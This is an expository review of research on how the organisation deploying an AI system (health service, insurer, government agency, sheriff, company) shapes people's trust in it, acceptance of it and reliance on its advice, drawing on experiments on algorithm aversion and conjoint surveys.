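# How the identity of an AI's deployer shapes public willingness to rely on it

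## What does it mean to rely on an AI, and who is its deployer?

People rely on an AI system when they act on its advice or let it decide something for them. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied reliance for years, mostly by comparing advice from a machine with advice from a person. Governments, companies, political campaigns and foreign firms all offer AI systems to the public, and several of them may use the same underlying model. More recently, researchers have studied whether people rely on the same system more or less depending on which organisation deploys it.

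A woman with a worn knee wants to know whether to have surgery this year. She could ask the assistant in her public health service's app, her private insurer's chatbot, or the chatbot of a party campaigning on hospital waiting times. Suppose all three run on the same language model and return the same sentence: "Try six months of physiotherapy first." She would probably take this as medical advice if it came from the health service. If it came from the insurer, it might look like a way to delay paying for surgery, and if it came from the party, she may wonder why a political campaign is advising her about her knee.

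The case is invented, but the supply arrangement is ordinary. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has a category called general-purpose models for those that can go into many different downstream systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page contains the definitions of this category and of the organisations involved.

### The organisations behind a system

Under the Act, a deployer is any person, public authority, agency or other body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. The health service, the insurer and the campaign are all deployers, but the woman is not. Earlier drafts of the law called this role the "user" (Yesiltuna, 2026), which could be confusing because most people would say the woman is the user.

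The developer is the organisation that built the system. The Act's nearest term, "provider", is wider: it also covers a body that has someone else develop a system and then puts it into service under its own name. So a health service that commissions an assistant and brands it could be provider and deployer at once in law, although it developed nothing. An overseer checks the deployer or the system. The Act's market surveillance authorities do this, as do the outside bodies that test and certify systems, and courts, auditors and appeals panels can do it as well. (Deployers also have legal duties of their own, which matter for how oversight should work.)

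The owner is whoever controls the developer or the deployer, such as a foreign parent company or a state. Article 3 defines 68 terms, but "owner" is not one of them. Members of the public may still care about ownership, and a familiar domestic brand can have a foreign owner.

Experiments often blur the roles of developer and deployer. In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) surveyed UK residents, who preferred systems for processing visa and parking permits that didn't involve a private company. A public authority issues the permit in every version and the company only supplies the technology, so the experiment varies the developer and holds the deployer fixed. It therefore doesn't show whether people prefer a public deployer to a corporate one.

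Other studies vary who oversees AI rather than who deploys it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI, some led by governments and others relying on technology firms to regulate themselves. Respondents chose the government-led proposals about 3 percentage points more often, though Brazilians slightly favored self-regulation. Someone could want the state to regulate AI and still prefer a bank's chatbot to a ministry's.

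A deployer effect is the difference in reliance or acceptance that comes from changing only the named organisation behind an AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) instead examines how a government's use of AI affects trust in that government. Participants read about governments using AI, and the researchers then measured this trust. Descriptions of AI doing routine work with tangible benefits raised it compared with purely human management, while descriptions that brought out the tensions of delegating to AI lowered it.

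### Trust, acceptance and reliance

Studies in this area measure three kinds of outcome, and a result for one of them need not hold for the others.

Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire. In *From tools to thieves*, for example, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 12,000 Americans, measuring trust in AI with three items and willingness to adopt it with five more. The questions were about AI in general and did not specify a deployer. Many such scales go back to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. Trust in this sense is a willingness to take a risk, which is different from actually taking it.

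Horvath and colleagues define acceptance of AI in public services as agreement that it is appropriate for a given purpose. Acceptance matters most where people aren't given advice they can choose to follow. For example, the visa office, not the applicant, relies on the system that sorts visa applications. According to the Act's preamble, using a system may affect people other than the deployer (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 13 Deployer*).

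Reliance is behaviour, such as whether the woman books the physiotherapy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of studies of people making decisions with AI help, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as something an observer can see case by case. People may have to rely on a system they distrust. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes staff who follow an AI's output because procedure leaves them little choice. It also describes the reverse, in which people think a system is trustworthy but turn down its advice on a particular task.

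There is direct evidence that stated trust in an AI and reliance on its advice can change separately. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 participants interacted with an AI that tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. Some saw a label that disclosed either this tendency or its likely impact on them. Both labels lowered stated trust slightly, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but had only a limited effect on how much the advice swayed people. If a deployer's name works like a warning label, a survey could show a clear loss of trust while behaviour hardly changes. Only behavioural experiments can show whether names do work that way.

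### Weight of advice

The usual measure of reliance on numerical advice is the weight of advice. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. The measure is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person's first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and their final estimate is 110, the weight is (110 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. If the same advice has a weight of 0.40 under another deployer's name, the final estimate is 116 and the deployer effect is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Nobody can make the same first estimate twice with a fresh mind, so researchers randomly assign people to one name or the other and compare the group averages.

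*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) provides one way to interpret the 0.15 difference in weight. It models a person as averaging their own view with the advice according to how precise each seems. In that model, a weight of w means that the advice seems w / (1 − w) times as precise as the person's own starting view. A weight of 0.25 gives one third, and 0.40 gives two thirds. If people combine information this way, the change of name has doubled the apparent precision of the advice.

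The formula for weight of advice divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are close, small movements produce extreme values. With a first estimate of 138, advice of 140 and a final estimate of 144, the weight is 3. Researchers commonly drop the close cases and limit the rest to between zero and one, and such choices can affect the results. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 participants make forecasts for a city with advice from a municipal "enterprise" AI, a personal AI or a human expert. When they fitted a single weight to all the rounds for each source, the enterprise AI had the highest weight, at 0.65 against 0.55 for each of the others. When they averaged weight of advice person by person, it had the lowest, at 0.38 against 0.41 and 0.44. The fitted weight gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first estimate. The gaps between the person-by-person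 averages were also well within what chance could produce, and each source came with different tasks in a fixed order, so neither ranking shows an effect of the source's name. The change in ranking is still a good reason to check how a study computed its weights before making much of a small deployer effect.

Weight of advice can also be measured only for people who have seen the advice. In another part of the same experiment, participants had to type in a code quickly to get the personal AI's recommendation, and 20 of the 69 never got it in ten rounds. If a deployer's name discouraged people from opening an app, weight of advice would not reflect that effect.

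### What the experiments can isolate

The cleanest test of a name is a label-only design, in which every group meets the same output and only the stated source differs. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) includes a comparison of this sort. The same AI-written advice got better ratings for overall quality under an "Expert" label than with no label, by 0.47 standard deviations, while advice in an expert's style hardly gained or lost from relabelling. Because the text was constant, the label must account for the difference. (The outcome was a rating, though, so it says little about whether anyone would have moved money.)

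Such a design leaves out the real source. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that any experiment on AI labels that never varies the actual source can estimate the effect of the label but not that of the source. Some researchers therefore vary both. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) has participants judge financial advice with the correct label, no label or a wrong one. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people read health information written by a human or a language model, with a true or false label. They trusted AI-written text more than human-written text (3.85 against 3.62), but they trusted text with an AI label less than text with a human label (3.67 against 3.80).

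If the researchers had compared only correctly labelled texts, the AI's would have scored higher, at 3.78 to 3.67, and the better writing would have hidden the penalty for the AI label. Comparing a real health service's chatbot with a real insurer's has the same problem, because the two organisations may have given the model different instructions or data, so the name may not be the only difference.

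Researchers can't study many decisions in a laboratory. No ethics board would let them refuse real visas at random, for example. Instead, they use vignettes, which are short descriptions of a situation with some details changed between respondents, or conjoint experiments, in which people choose between systems whose features vary at random. In the study by Horvath and colleagues, those features included accuracy, cost, appeals, data sharing and the degree of human involvement, as well as the private company. Because the features vary at random, researchers can estimate how much each one shifts people's choices on average.

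However, even when the wording of a scenario is randomised, it can change beliefs other than the one being studied. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that describing a country as "a democracy" also changes respondents' beliefs about where it is. An experiment can isolate the effect of a belief about one feature only if background beliefs stay the same across groups, a condition they call information equivalence. Replacing "health service" with "insurer" will very likely change what people assume about accuracy, data use and the chance of a successful appeal.

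Asking respondents to think in the abstract did not help, while spelling out background details helped only with those details and others closely tied to them. A conjoint does some of this already, since it states several features next to the name. Dafoe and colleagues propose writing chance into the story, which here might mean saying that a lottery decided whether the health service or the insurer would run the tool. This tended to even out all the background beliefs they checked, though it brings other complications.

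How much of a problem this is depends on the question. The inferences people draw from a deployer's name are part of the name's total effect, but they confound a test of whether people object to insurers as such, with accuracy and appeals held equal.

The other worry is that people's answers about hypothetical cases may not match what they do. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared survey choices with real Swiss referendums on immigrants' citizenship applications. The best design, a conjoint with two profiles side by side, came within about 2 percentage points of the real effects on average. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, found a much weaker match. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers, then showed nearly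 identical applicants to the same employers in a survey eight weeks later. The answers of the 480 who completed it did not correspond well with what employers had done, even among respondents who took the survey seriously.

The Swiss voters read a short description and said yes or no, and the survey asked people to do roughly the same. Whether a visa office should use AI is a similar question, so conjoint results about acceptance are probably fairly credible. Acting on advice about a knee or a mortgage is less like answering a survey, so the German result is more of a concern there.

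### What people judge when they judge a deployer

Mayer and colleagues base trust on three judgements: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a specific domain, so an insurer may be very good at pricing risk but know little about knees. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do you good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the belief that it keeps to principles you find acceptable. Most people would say a firm that openly pursues profit at any cost lacks integrity, however consistent it is. Someone can rate the same party high on one judgement and low on another. The woman might think her insurer highly able but doubt that it wishes her well, or think the campaign sincere but medically ignorant.

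Their theory concerns a party that seems to act with a will of its own. This arguably describes an organisation better than a piece of software, so the theory is well suited to studying deployers. In an experiment that changes only the deployer's name, the software's ability stays the same, but people may not assume so. The name can also change what they believe about the motives behind the advice.

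Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is for the task at hand. Raees and Papangelis similarly describe appropriate trust as a match between perception and actual performance, and distinguish it from appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. In an experiment that changes only the deployer's label, the advice is equally good under both names, so someone starting from the same estimate can't be right to give it a weight of 0.25 under one name and 0.40 under the other. Outside the laboratory, a name may carry real information about reliability, but checking this requires a separate measure of the system's accuracy.

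## Do people follow machines more or less readily than human advisers?

People often give a machine's advice more weight than a stranger's until they see the machine make mistakes. After that, many go back to human judgement, even when the human makes larger mistakes. Nearly all the experiments behind these findings involved a machine with no particular organisation running it, so they provide limited evidence about the effect of deployers.

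### Losing confidence after errors

Statistical formulas outperformed human experts at forecasting long before modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which they did so, and a later analysis of 136 studies found an average advantage of 10%. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated why many people still preferred human forecasters.

In their first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They used application data, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict how well real students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. In a practice stage, some participants made 15 forecasts and saw the right answers, some saw how well the model did, some did both, and some skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their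 own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast close to the truth.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, although it was more accurate than they were. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among those who skipped the practice stage and 2.49 among those who saw only the model's results. People's own errors were larger than the model's, but seeing them did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

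Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when participants chose between the model and another person, and when the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers. In the airline task, people's average error was almost twice the model's. Across five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform, and 610 saw the model outperform the human. Even those 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the airline studies this difference could have been due to chance.

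Seeing the model perform sometimes reduced people's reliance on it only modestly. The largest study had 1,036 participants. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Participants with no practice expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Some loss of confidence was therefore reasonable, but betting against the model was a mistake because it was still more accurate than the participants.

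More people will use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In a draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst and colleagues report telling 288 participants that a model for predicting pupils' maths scores was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In another experiment with 816 people, 47% chose a model they couldn't change, while 71%, 71% and 68% chose one they could adjust by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles respectively. The size of the permitted adjustment therefore made little difference. People who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model.

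People may want this control whether the advice comes from a machine or a person. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another untrained participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

### Giving a machine's advice more weight

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments that seemed to contradict a general aversion to algorithms. Most of them measured how much weight participants gave to the same advice when it was labelled as coming from either people or an algorithm.

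In three tasks, participants relied more on advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than on advice labelled as coming from people. The first task was to guess a man's weight from a photograph. The advice, 163 pounds, was one pound off the true weight. It was the average of 415 earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could honestly attribute it to people or to an algorithm. The weight of advice, which measures how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice, was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. It was 0.37 against 0.21 for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 0.38 against 0.26 for predictions of how attractive and funny one person would find another. Before seeing the results of that last task, 119 academic researchers predicted that participants would favour the human advice.

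Even when people give a machine's advice more weight than a person's, they may underuse it more. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the advice as coming either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that used 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved about halfway towards one stranger's guess and nearly all the way towards an average of 314. By that standard, they fell short by 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm.

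### Why both results can hold

Much of the difference comes from whether people have seen how well the algorithm performs. Participants in the appreciation experiments didn't learn how accurate it was before using its advice. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from *Algorithm Aversion* without the practice stage, and 66% of participants chose the algorithm's estimate over their own. In the original studies, too, people who had seen no results either preferred the model or were about evenly split.

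People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In the borrowed airline task, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while 66% chose it over their own. Someone who rejects a machine's advice may have too much faith in their own judgement, and might have rejected a person's advice too.

Logg and colleagues asked 301 online participants and 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government, to make geopolitical and business forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it was attributed to an algorithm or to humans. When the advice was attributed to an algorithm, they were less accurate than the lay participants, who had listened to it.

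The human advisers in these experiments were mostly anonymous participants with no special knowledge. In older research that Logg and colleagues describe, people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's. They note that this comparison is hard to interpret because a doctor may well deserve more weight. Other older studies found that people preferred friends to recommender systems for books, films and jokes. The fact that these are matters of taste can't fully explain the preference, since people predicting romantic attraction also relied more on advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's. But friends know your taste, an advantage the strangers in the attraction task lacked.

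### Beliefs about ability, or plain dislike?

If people do prefer a human adviser, they may think the human more able, or they may dislike taking advice from a machine however good it is. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates the two in a model of someone judging an answer. In simplified form:

aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

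The factor w lies between 0 and 1 and is large when the answer is hard to check, because the person then relies on beliefs about the source. Suppose someone rates human ability 2 points higher than an algorithm's and has an extra dislike of algorithms worth 1 point. Their aversion is 0.8 × 2 + 1 = 2.6 when the answer is hard to check and w is 0.8, but only 0.1 × 2 + 1 = 1.2 when it is easy to check and w is 0.1. Better evidence shrinks only the part due to beliefs, so comparing the two kinds of question should show whether the aversion comes from those beliefs or from dislike.

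Antoniou tested this on 349 people in the UK, who earned £0.50 each time they correctly judged whether an answer to an economics question was right. They saw five answers, attributed to academic economists, chatbots or nobody. Some got questions with clear mathematical answers, and others got questions about policy or likely outcomes, which call for more judgement.

The experiment found no clear aversion, so it couldn't show which cause was responsible. On a scale from −5 to 5 (answers judged correct minus answers judged incorrect), the economists' advantage was 0.26 on the judgement questions and −0.12 on the mathematical ones, and neither differed reliably from zero. The experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small to moderate effect, so it is weak evidence that no aversion exists.

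On the mathematical questions, attributing the answers to economists raised the score by 1.04 compared with giving no source, and attributing them to chatbots raised it by 1.16. Only 38 people saw these questions without a source, so the estimates are rough, but naming a source seems to have mattered more than whether the source was human.

The results differ for health advice. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which someone asks about eating eggs with high cholesterol, going to hospital with chest discomfort, or freezing eggs to preserve fertility. The adviser was a licensed nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. In the cholesterol and chest cases, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, against 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. They were also more inclined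 to say the patient should follow the nurse's advice.

The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that matched common expectations scored 3.46 for credibility, while accurate but surprising advice scored 3.12. Content had a larger effect than source on judgments of whether the patient should follow the advice.

The contrast with the earlier findings of algorithm appreciation is less surprising given that the human adviser here was a licensed professional. Participants rated fictional cases, so the results don't show what a patient with chest pain would do. Landrum and colleagues also excluded anyone who couldn't identify the adviser, so the results apply only to people who noticed the source.

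In *Human Trust in AI*, a selective survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that people rely on AI selectively rather than showing general aversion or appreciation, and that the useful question is whether their reliance matches how well the system performs. Irlenbusch lists distrust of institutions among the reasons people underuse helpful AI. Such distrust could lead someone to reject one deployer's system but accept the same system from another, though the experiments above weren't designed to detect this.

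### A machine with no visible owner

The table shows how the researchers described the origin of each machine.

| Experiments | Description of the machine's origin |
|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, business students | "the admissions office had created" the model |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, maths scores | "thoughtful analysts" put the model together |
| Logg and colleagues, airline passengers | "experienced transportation analysts" developed the model |
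| Logg and colleagues, other tasks | "an algorithm", sometimes one based on earlier participants' estimates |
| Antoniou | several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Claude |
| Landrum and colleagues | ChatGPT, developed by OpenAI, or an AI nurse from no named organisation |

None of these experiments presented the same machine as deployed by two different organisations, so none can estimate a deployer effect. The admissions office comes closest to being a deployer, but participants in those studies all read the same description and played members of the office's staff. To them the model was an in-house tool, although the researchers had built it. Antoniou named well-known brands but listed them together, so participants could not judge the answers by a single company's reputation.

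When participants read the word "algorithm", they probably thought of a method rather than an organisation with its own interests. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define the word, 42% described mathematics or calculation, 26% a step-by-step procedure and 14% logic or a formula.

The forecasting experiments also gave participants little reason to question motives. Accurate forecasts could earn them money, and nobody gained from misleading them. In Mayer and colleagues' terms for trust, the experiments mainly concerned ability and barely involved benevolence. By contrast, if the insurer's chatbot wrongly recommended physiotherapy, a patient might see the mistake as a sign of bad intentions as well as poor accuracy. The admissions task cannot show whether such suspicion would make people give up on the machine faster.

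Dietvorst and colleagues, who founded this line of research, said they had not explored the effect of the designer's expertise. They expected people to be more willing to use algorithms built by experts than ones built by amateurs.

The health experiment compares ChatGPT, a famous commercial product, with an AI nurse from no named organisation, and credibility ratings for the two did not reliably differ. This isn't good evidence that brands don't matter, because only the AI nurse was specialised in medicine, and a benefit from that training could have cancelled out a benefit from ChatGPT's familiarity. Landrum and colleagues add that participants may have made their own assumptions about who regulated the AI nurse or which institution it belonged to.

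Those assumptions could matter, because people more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), while there was no such link for ChatGPT. Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse appealed to sceptics because it seemed medically expert yet independent of the medical establishment. If so, putting a hospital's name on it might remove that appeal for them.

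In the three older estimation tasks described above, labelling advice as an algorithm's rather than other people's raised the weight participants gave it by 0.12 to 0.16. If a distrusted deployer's name lowered that weight by 0.15, the weight given to the song forecasts labelled as an algorithm's would fall from 0.37 to 0.22, close to the 0.21 for the same forecasts labelled as other people's.

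## Does it matter whether a public body or a company runs the system?

People are slightly less willing to accept AI in a public service if a private company built it, but they care more about the system's accuracy and cost. They also trust some public bodies with AI more than others. But few researchers have compared a public body and a company deploying the same system, and most of the evidence is about what people say they would accept.

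### When a company builds a government's system

In December 2019, Horvath and colleagues surveyed 2,143 UK residents about systems that the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, might use to help decide on work visas. Each person saw five pairs of systems and picked the one they preferred in each pair. The table shows how much, on average, changing one feature of a system affected the chance that people picked it.

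| Feature | Change | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per application | £10 to £1,000 | −20 |
| Cost per application | £10 to £100 | −8 |
| Accuracy | 80% to 99% | +18 |
| Accuracy | 80% to 90% | +8 |
| Appeals | possible to not possible | −9 |
| Developer | Home Office to private company | −5 |
| Developer | Home Office to university researchers | −1 |
| Details of the algorithm | available to not available | −3 |

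Having a private developer reduced support modestly, by about half as much as having no way to appeal and a quarter as much as a £1,000 cost. Raising accuracy by 10 percentage points increased support by 8 points, so a company's system could offset this loss by being right about 6 percentage points more often, assuming support rises evenly with accuracy over that range.

Systems from university researchers received about as much support as the Home Office's own (the 1-point difference could be due to chance). Since university researchers are also outsiders to the ministry, respondents probably weren't objecting to outsourcing in general. Horvath and colleagues had expected people to worry that private profit would jeopardise the public interest, which would explain why only the company lost support. But British people may also think of universities as more or less public bodies. Giving officials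 a larger share of the decision did not noticeably reduce the company's disadvantage.

The estimate comes only from comparisons of visa systems. Respondents also compared systems for parking permits, but the developer did not vary in those comparisons. Most UK residents will never apply for a UK work visa, so most respondents were judging a system that makes decisions about other people.

More importantly, the Home Office remains the deployer throughout. A company that ran the visa office itself would also choose how to use the software and handle complaints, and respondents might mind that much more than a company writing the code. On the other hand, the 5-point penalty may overstate how much the developer matters in practice, because the survey told every respondent who the developer was, while real applicants may never learn it.

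*Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2019) reports American experiments on forecasts of political events and criminal reoffending. People trusted algorithms quite highly compared with other sources of advice, even with little information about them. A conjoint experiment also suggested that the public cared little about several features that commonly concern scholars.

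In a related experiment, *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation*, Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) tested directly whether the source of an algorithm matters. They asked 661 American adults to choose between algorithms that a judge might use in criminal sentencing. The algorithms differed in who designed them, what role humans had, where the data came from, how many past defendants' records they used, how many facts about a defendant they considered, and whether the code was open. The number of records and the number of facts had the strongest effects on people's choices.

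The designer's identity therefore mattered less than the apparent quantity of data, though the result is compatible with a penalty of about 5 points, like the one in the UK. Respondents weren't told how accurate any of the algorithms were, so they may have used the amount of data as a stand-in for accuracy. It is not a very good stand-in. Waggoner and colleagues cite earlier research in which an algorithm using two facts about a defendant performed as well as a well-known commercial one using 137. As in the visa experiment, the deployer stayed the same, since the judge would use the algorithm whoever had designed it.

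### Companies and public bodies that use AI

Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, come closer to comparing deployers. In surveys between July 2020 and April 2021, they asked Americans how much they trusted the people in charge of various institutions "to do what is best for society". Some respondents saw only the type of institution, such as "American companies", while others saw "American companies that use Artificial Intelligence systems". Answers ranged from 1 to 7, and Collins and Jones count anything below 4 as distrust.

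| Institution | Trust with no mention of AI | Trust if it uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 |

Using AI lowered trust in the police by 0.80 points, in companies by 0.42 and in hospitals by 0.36, but it raised trust in government agencies by about 0.2. Even after this gain, government agencies were the least trusted of the four, slightly behind companies. The police, who are also a public body, lost the most trust. These results therefore don't show that Americans prefer government AI to corporate AI.

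Collins and Jones suggest that government agencies may have gained because Americans trust the government even less than they trust AI. To see how this could work, suppose people average their trust in the institution with their trust in AI, and that their trust in AI is 3.3. The averages would be about 3.9 for the police, 3.8 for hospitals, 3.5 for companies and 3.2 for government agencies. These are all within 0.2 of the actual results, and they go in the right direction for all four institutions. However, the survey did not measure trust in AI separately, and 3.3 is a number chosen to fit the results, so this illustrates the explanation without testing it.

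If people do average in this way, mentioning AI would make deployers seem more alike. The gap between the police and government agencies did shrink, from 1.48 points without AI to 0.49 with it, but the gap between hospitals and companies hardly changed (0.62 to 0.68).

Some of the loss of trust in companies may have little to do with AI. Implicit bias training, which aims to make staff aware of unconscious prejudice, lowered trust in companies to 3.29, as much as AI did. Smartphone apps also lowered it, but by less. Trust in the police was lower with AI than with any of the other tools. Collins and Jones didn't test other tools with hospitals or government agencies, so we can't tell from their study whether the government's gain in trust is specific to AI.

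The question was also about leaders' intentions towards society, and a person might doubt those intentions but still think the institution's software works. The question covers something like what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence, and leaves out ability. Hospitals might do even better on a question about ability, at least for medical advice.

### Local police or the FBI?

The police results may depend on which police force people have in mind. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues asked 4,198 Americans to imagine that either their local sheriff's office or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was considering an AI tool. The experiment, which had a 2 × 2 × 2 design, also varied whether the tool predicted where crime was likely or reviewed cases for signs of misconduct by officers. The third factor was whether respondents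 read that the agency lacked the resources and in-house expertise to use the tool fully, though it hoped to have them in future. Every version included a warning from researchers and non-profit organisations that such tools may make errors and invade privacy.

On five-point scales, naming the sheriff instead of the FBI had these effects:

| Outcome | Sheriff compared with FBI |
|---|---|
| Trust that the agency will use the tool responsibly | +0.27 |
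| Willingness to pay more tax to fund it | +0.14 |
| Willingness to share personal data to improve it | +0.12 |
| Support for using the tool | +0.07 |

Average support was 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, both slightly on the side of opposition, and the difference could plausibly be chance (p = 0.066). So people trusted the sheriff more but were not much more supportive of the sheriff having the tool. This makes sense if many of them object to AI in policing regardless of which agency uses it.

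The results for tax and data are harder to reconcile with this. Paying tax and sharing data ask more of people than saying they support a plan, yet the agency's name affected willingness to do them more. These were still only survey answers, and nobody paid any tax or handed over any data. Schiff and colleagues suggest that trust may explain the results, because people who trusted the agency more were also much more willing to pay and share (correlations of 0.59 and 0.61).

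This is the clearest deployer effect so far, because the tool and the warning were the same for both agencies. But the experiment had no group that rated the sheriff and the FBI without any mention of AI. Americans may trust their sheriff more than the FBI in general, in which case the result would still be an effect of the deployer's name, but not one specific to AI.

Schiff and colleagues expected people to prefer the sheriff because local officers know the community and have ties to it. Politics may be another reason. Republicans trusted the sheriff's use of AI 0.64 points more than the FBI's, and strong Republicans 0.58 points more, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff's 0.09 points less. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so respondents may have inferred the deployer's party as well as its distance from them from the word "sheriff", which is another example of the information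 equivalence problem. An experiment that named a Democratic sheriff in some versions could help separate the effects of party and distance.

The statement about lacking resources and expertise made no detectable difference. This is surprising if people judge a deployer by its competence, because the agency had just admitted it wasn't ready to use the tool properly. Perhaps respondents assumed any agency would fix this before starting, especially as the statement ended optimistically. The tool's purpose didn't matter on average either, although Republicans were more favourable to predictive policing than to checks on officers. Respondents reacted more to who would use the tool than to whether the agency could use it well.

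### Does trust in government carry over to its AI?

In *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) found that people in the UK and Japan who trusted the government more were also more willing to let it use AI, as would be expected if trust in an agency carries over to its software. In November 2024 they asked people how much they supported AI doing routine and complex tasks in public administration. On a five-point scale, average support was 2.72 for routine tasks and 2.23 for complex ones in the UK, and 3.08 and 2.75 in Japan.

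For routine tasks in the UK, support was 0.134 points higher for each extra point of trust in government on a seven-point scale, after allowing for differences such as age, education and political leaning. The gap between people with the least and the most trust was therefore about 0.80 points (6 × 0.134), compared with 0.46 points in Japan.

These differences shrank to 0.38 in the UK and 0.28 in Japan once Pickering and colleagues also allowed for people's attitudes to AI, such as whether they found it frightening or beneficial. For complex tasks in the UK, the link with trust was no longer statistically reliable. Believing that AI has many benefits was a much stronger predictor than trust in government. In the UK, the people most convinced of AI's benefits scored 2.1 points higher on support for routine tasks than the least convinced.

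The shrinkage may reflect that some people are generally optimistic about both governments and technology, in which case the first set of figures exaggerated the role of trust. Or trusting the government may lead people to believe its assurances about AI, in which case allowing for attitudes to AI removes part of trust's effect. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which explanation is right.

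Pickering and colleagues did not ask about AI in companies, so their study also cannot show whether trust in government helps public deployers in particular. If people who trust the government are also keener on a bank's AI, and by the same amount, they may simply be more trusting of large organisations. If they are keener only on the government's AI, the deployer probably matters.

### What makes people trust a company with AI?

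Participants in the visa experiment could have taken "private company" to mean anything from a respected engineering firm to a notorious data broker. To find out which company characteristics affect trust, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore to rate how much they trusted unnamed AI companies in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*. Each participant read 40 short descriptions, the first 13 for practice. The descriptions varied five characteristics of the company, each with three levels.

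Transparency had the largest effect. A company that fully explained how its AI worked scored 1.82 points higher than one that explained nothing, and a selective explanation added 0.87. A company that thought about the benefits of its technology for society and listened to customers scored 1.52 points higher than one that did neither. Following international industry standards instead of the company's own added 0.62 points, and following national standards added 0.47.

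Reliability added only 0.14 points. Prissé and colleagues conclude that performance matters little to people, probably because they assume the technology will meet their ordinary needs. But even the lowest level of reliability described a product that could do its job in standard environments, and the higher levels added more complex ones. No product was described as getting one decision in five wrong, as some systems in the visa experiment were. The two results are therefore compatible, since people may care a lot about errors but not much about extra abilities they don't expect to use.

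The effects of openness and concern for society suggest that a company can earn trust through its conduct, even if people start out suspicious of companies. However, participants saw these virtues stated as facts. A real company would have to convince people that its explanations were complete and that it really listened, which would be harder for a company with a bad reputation.

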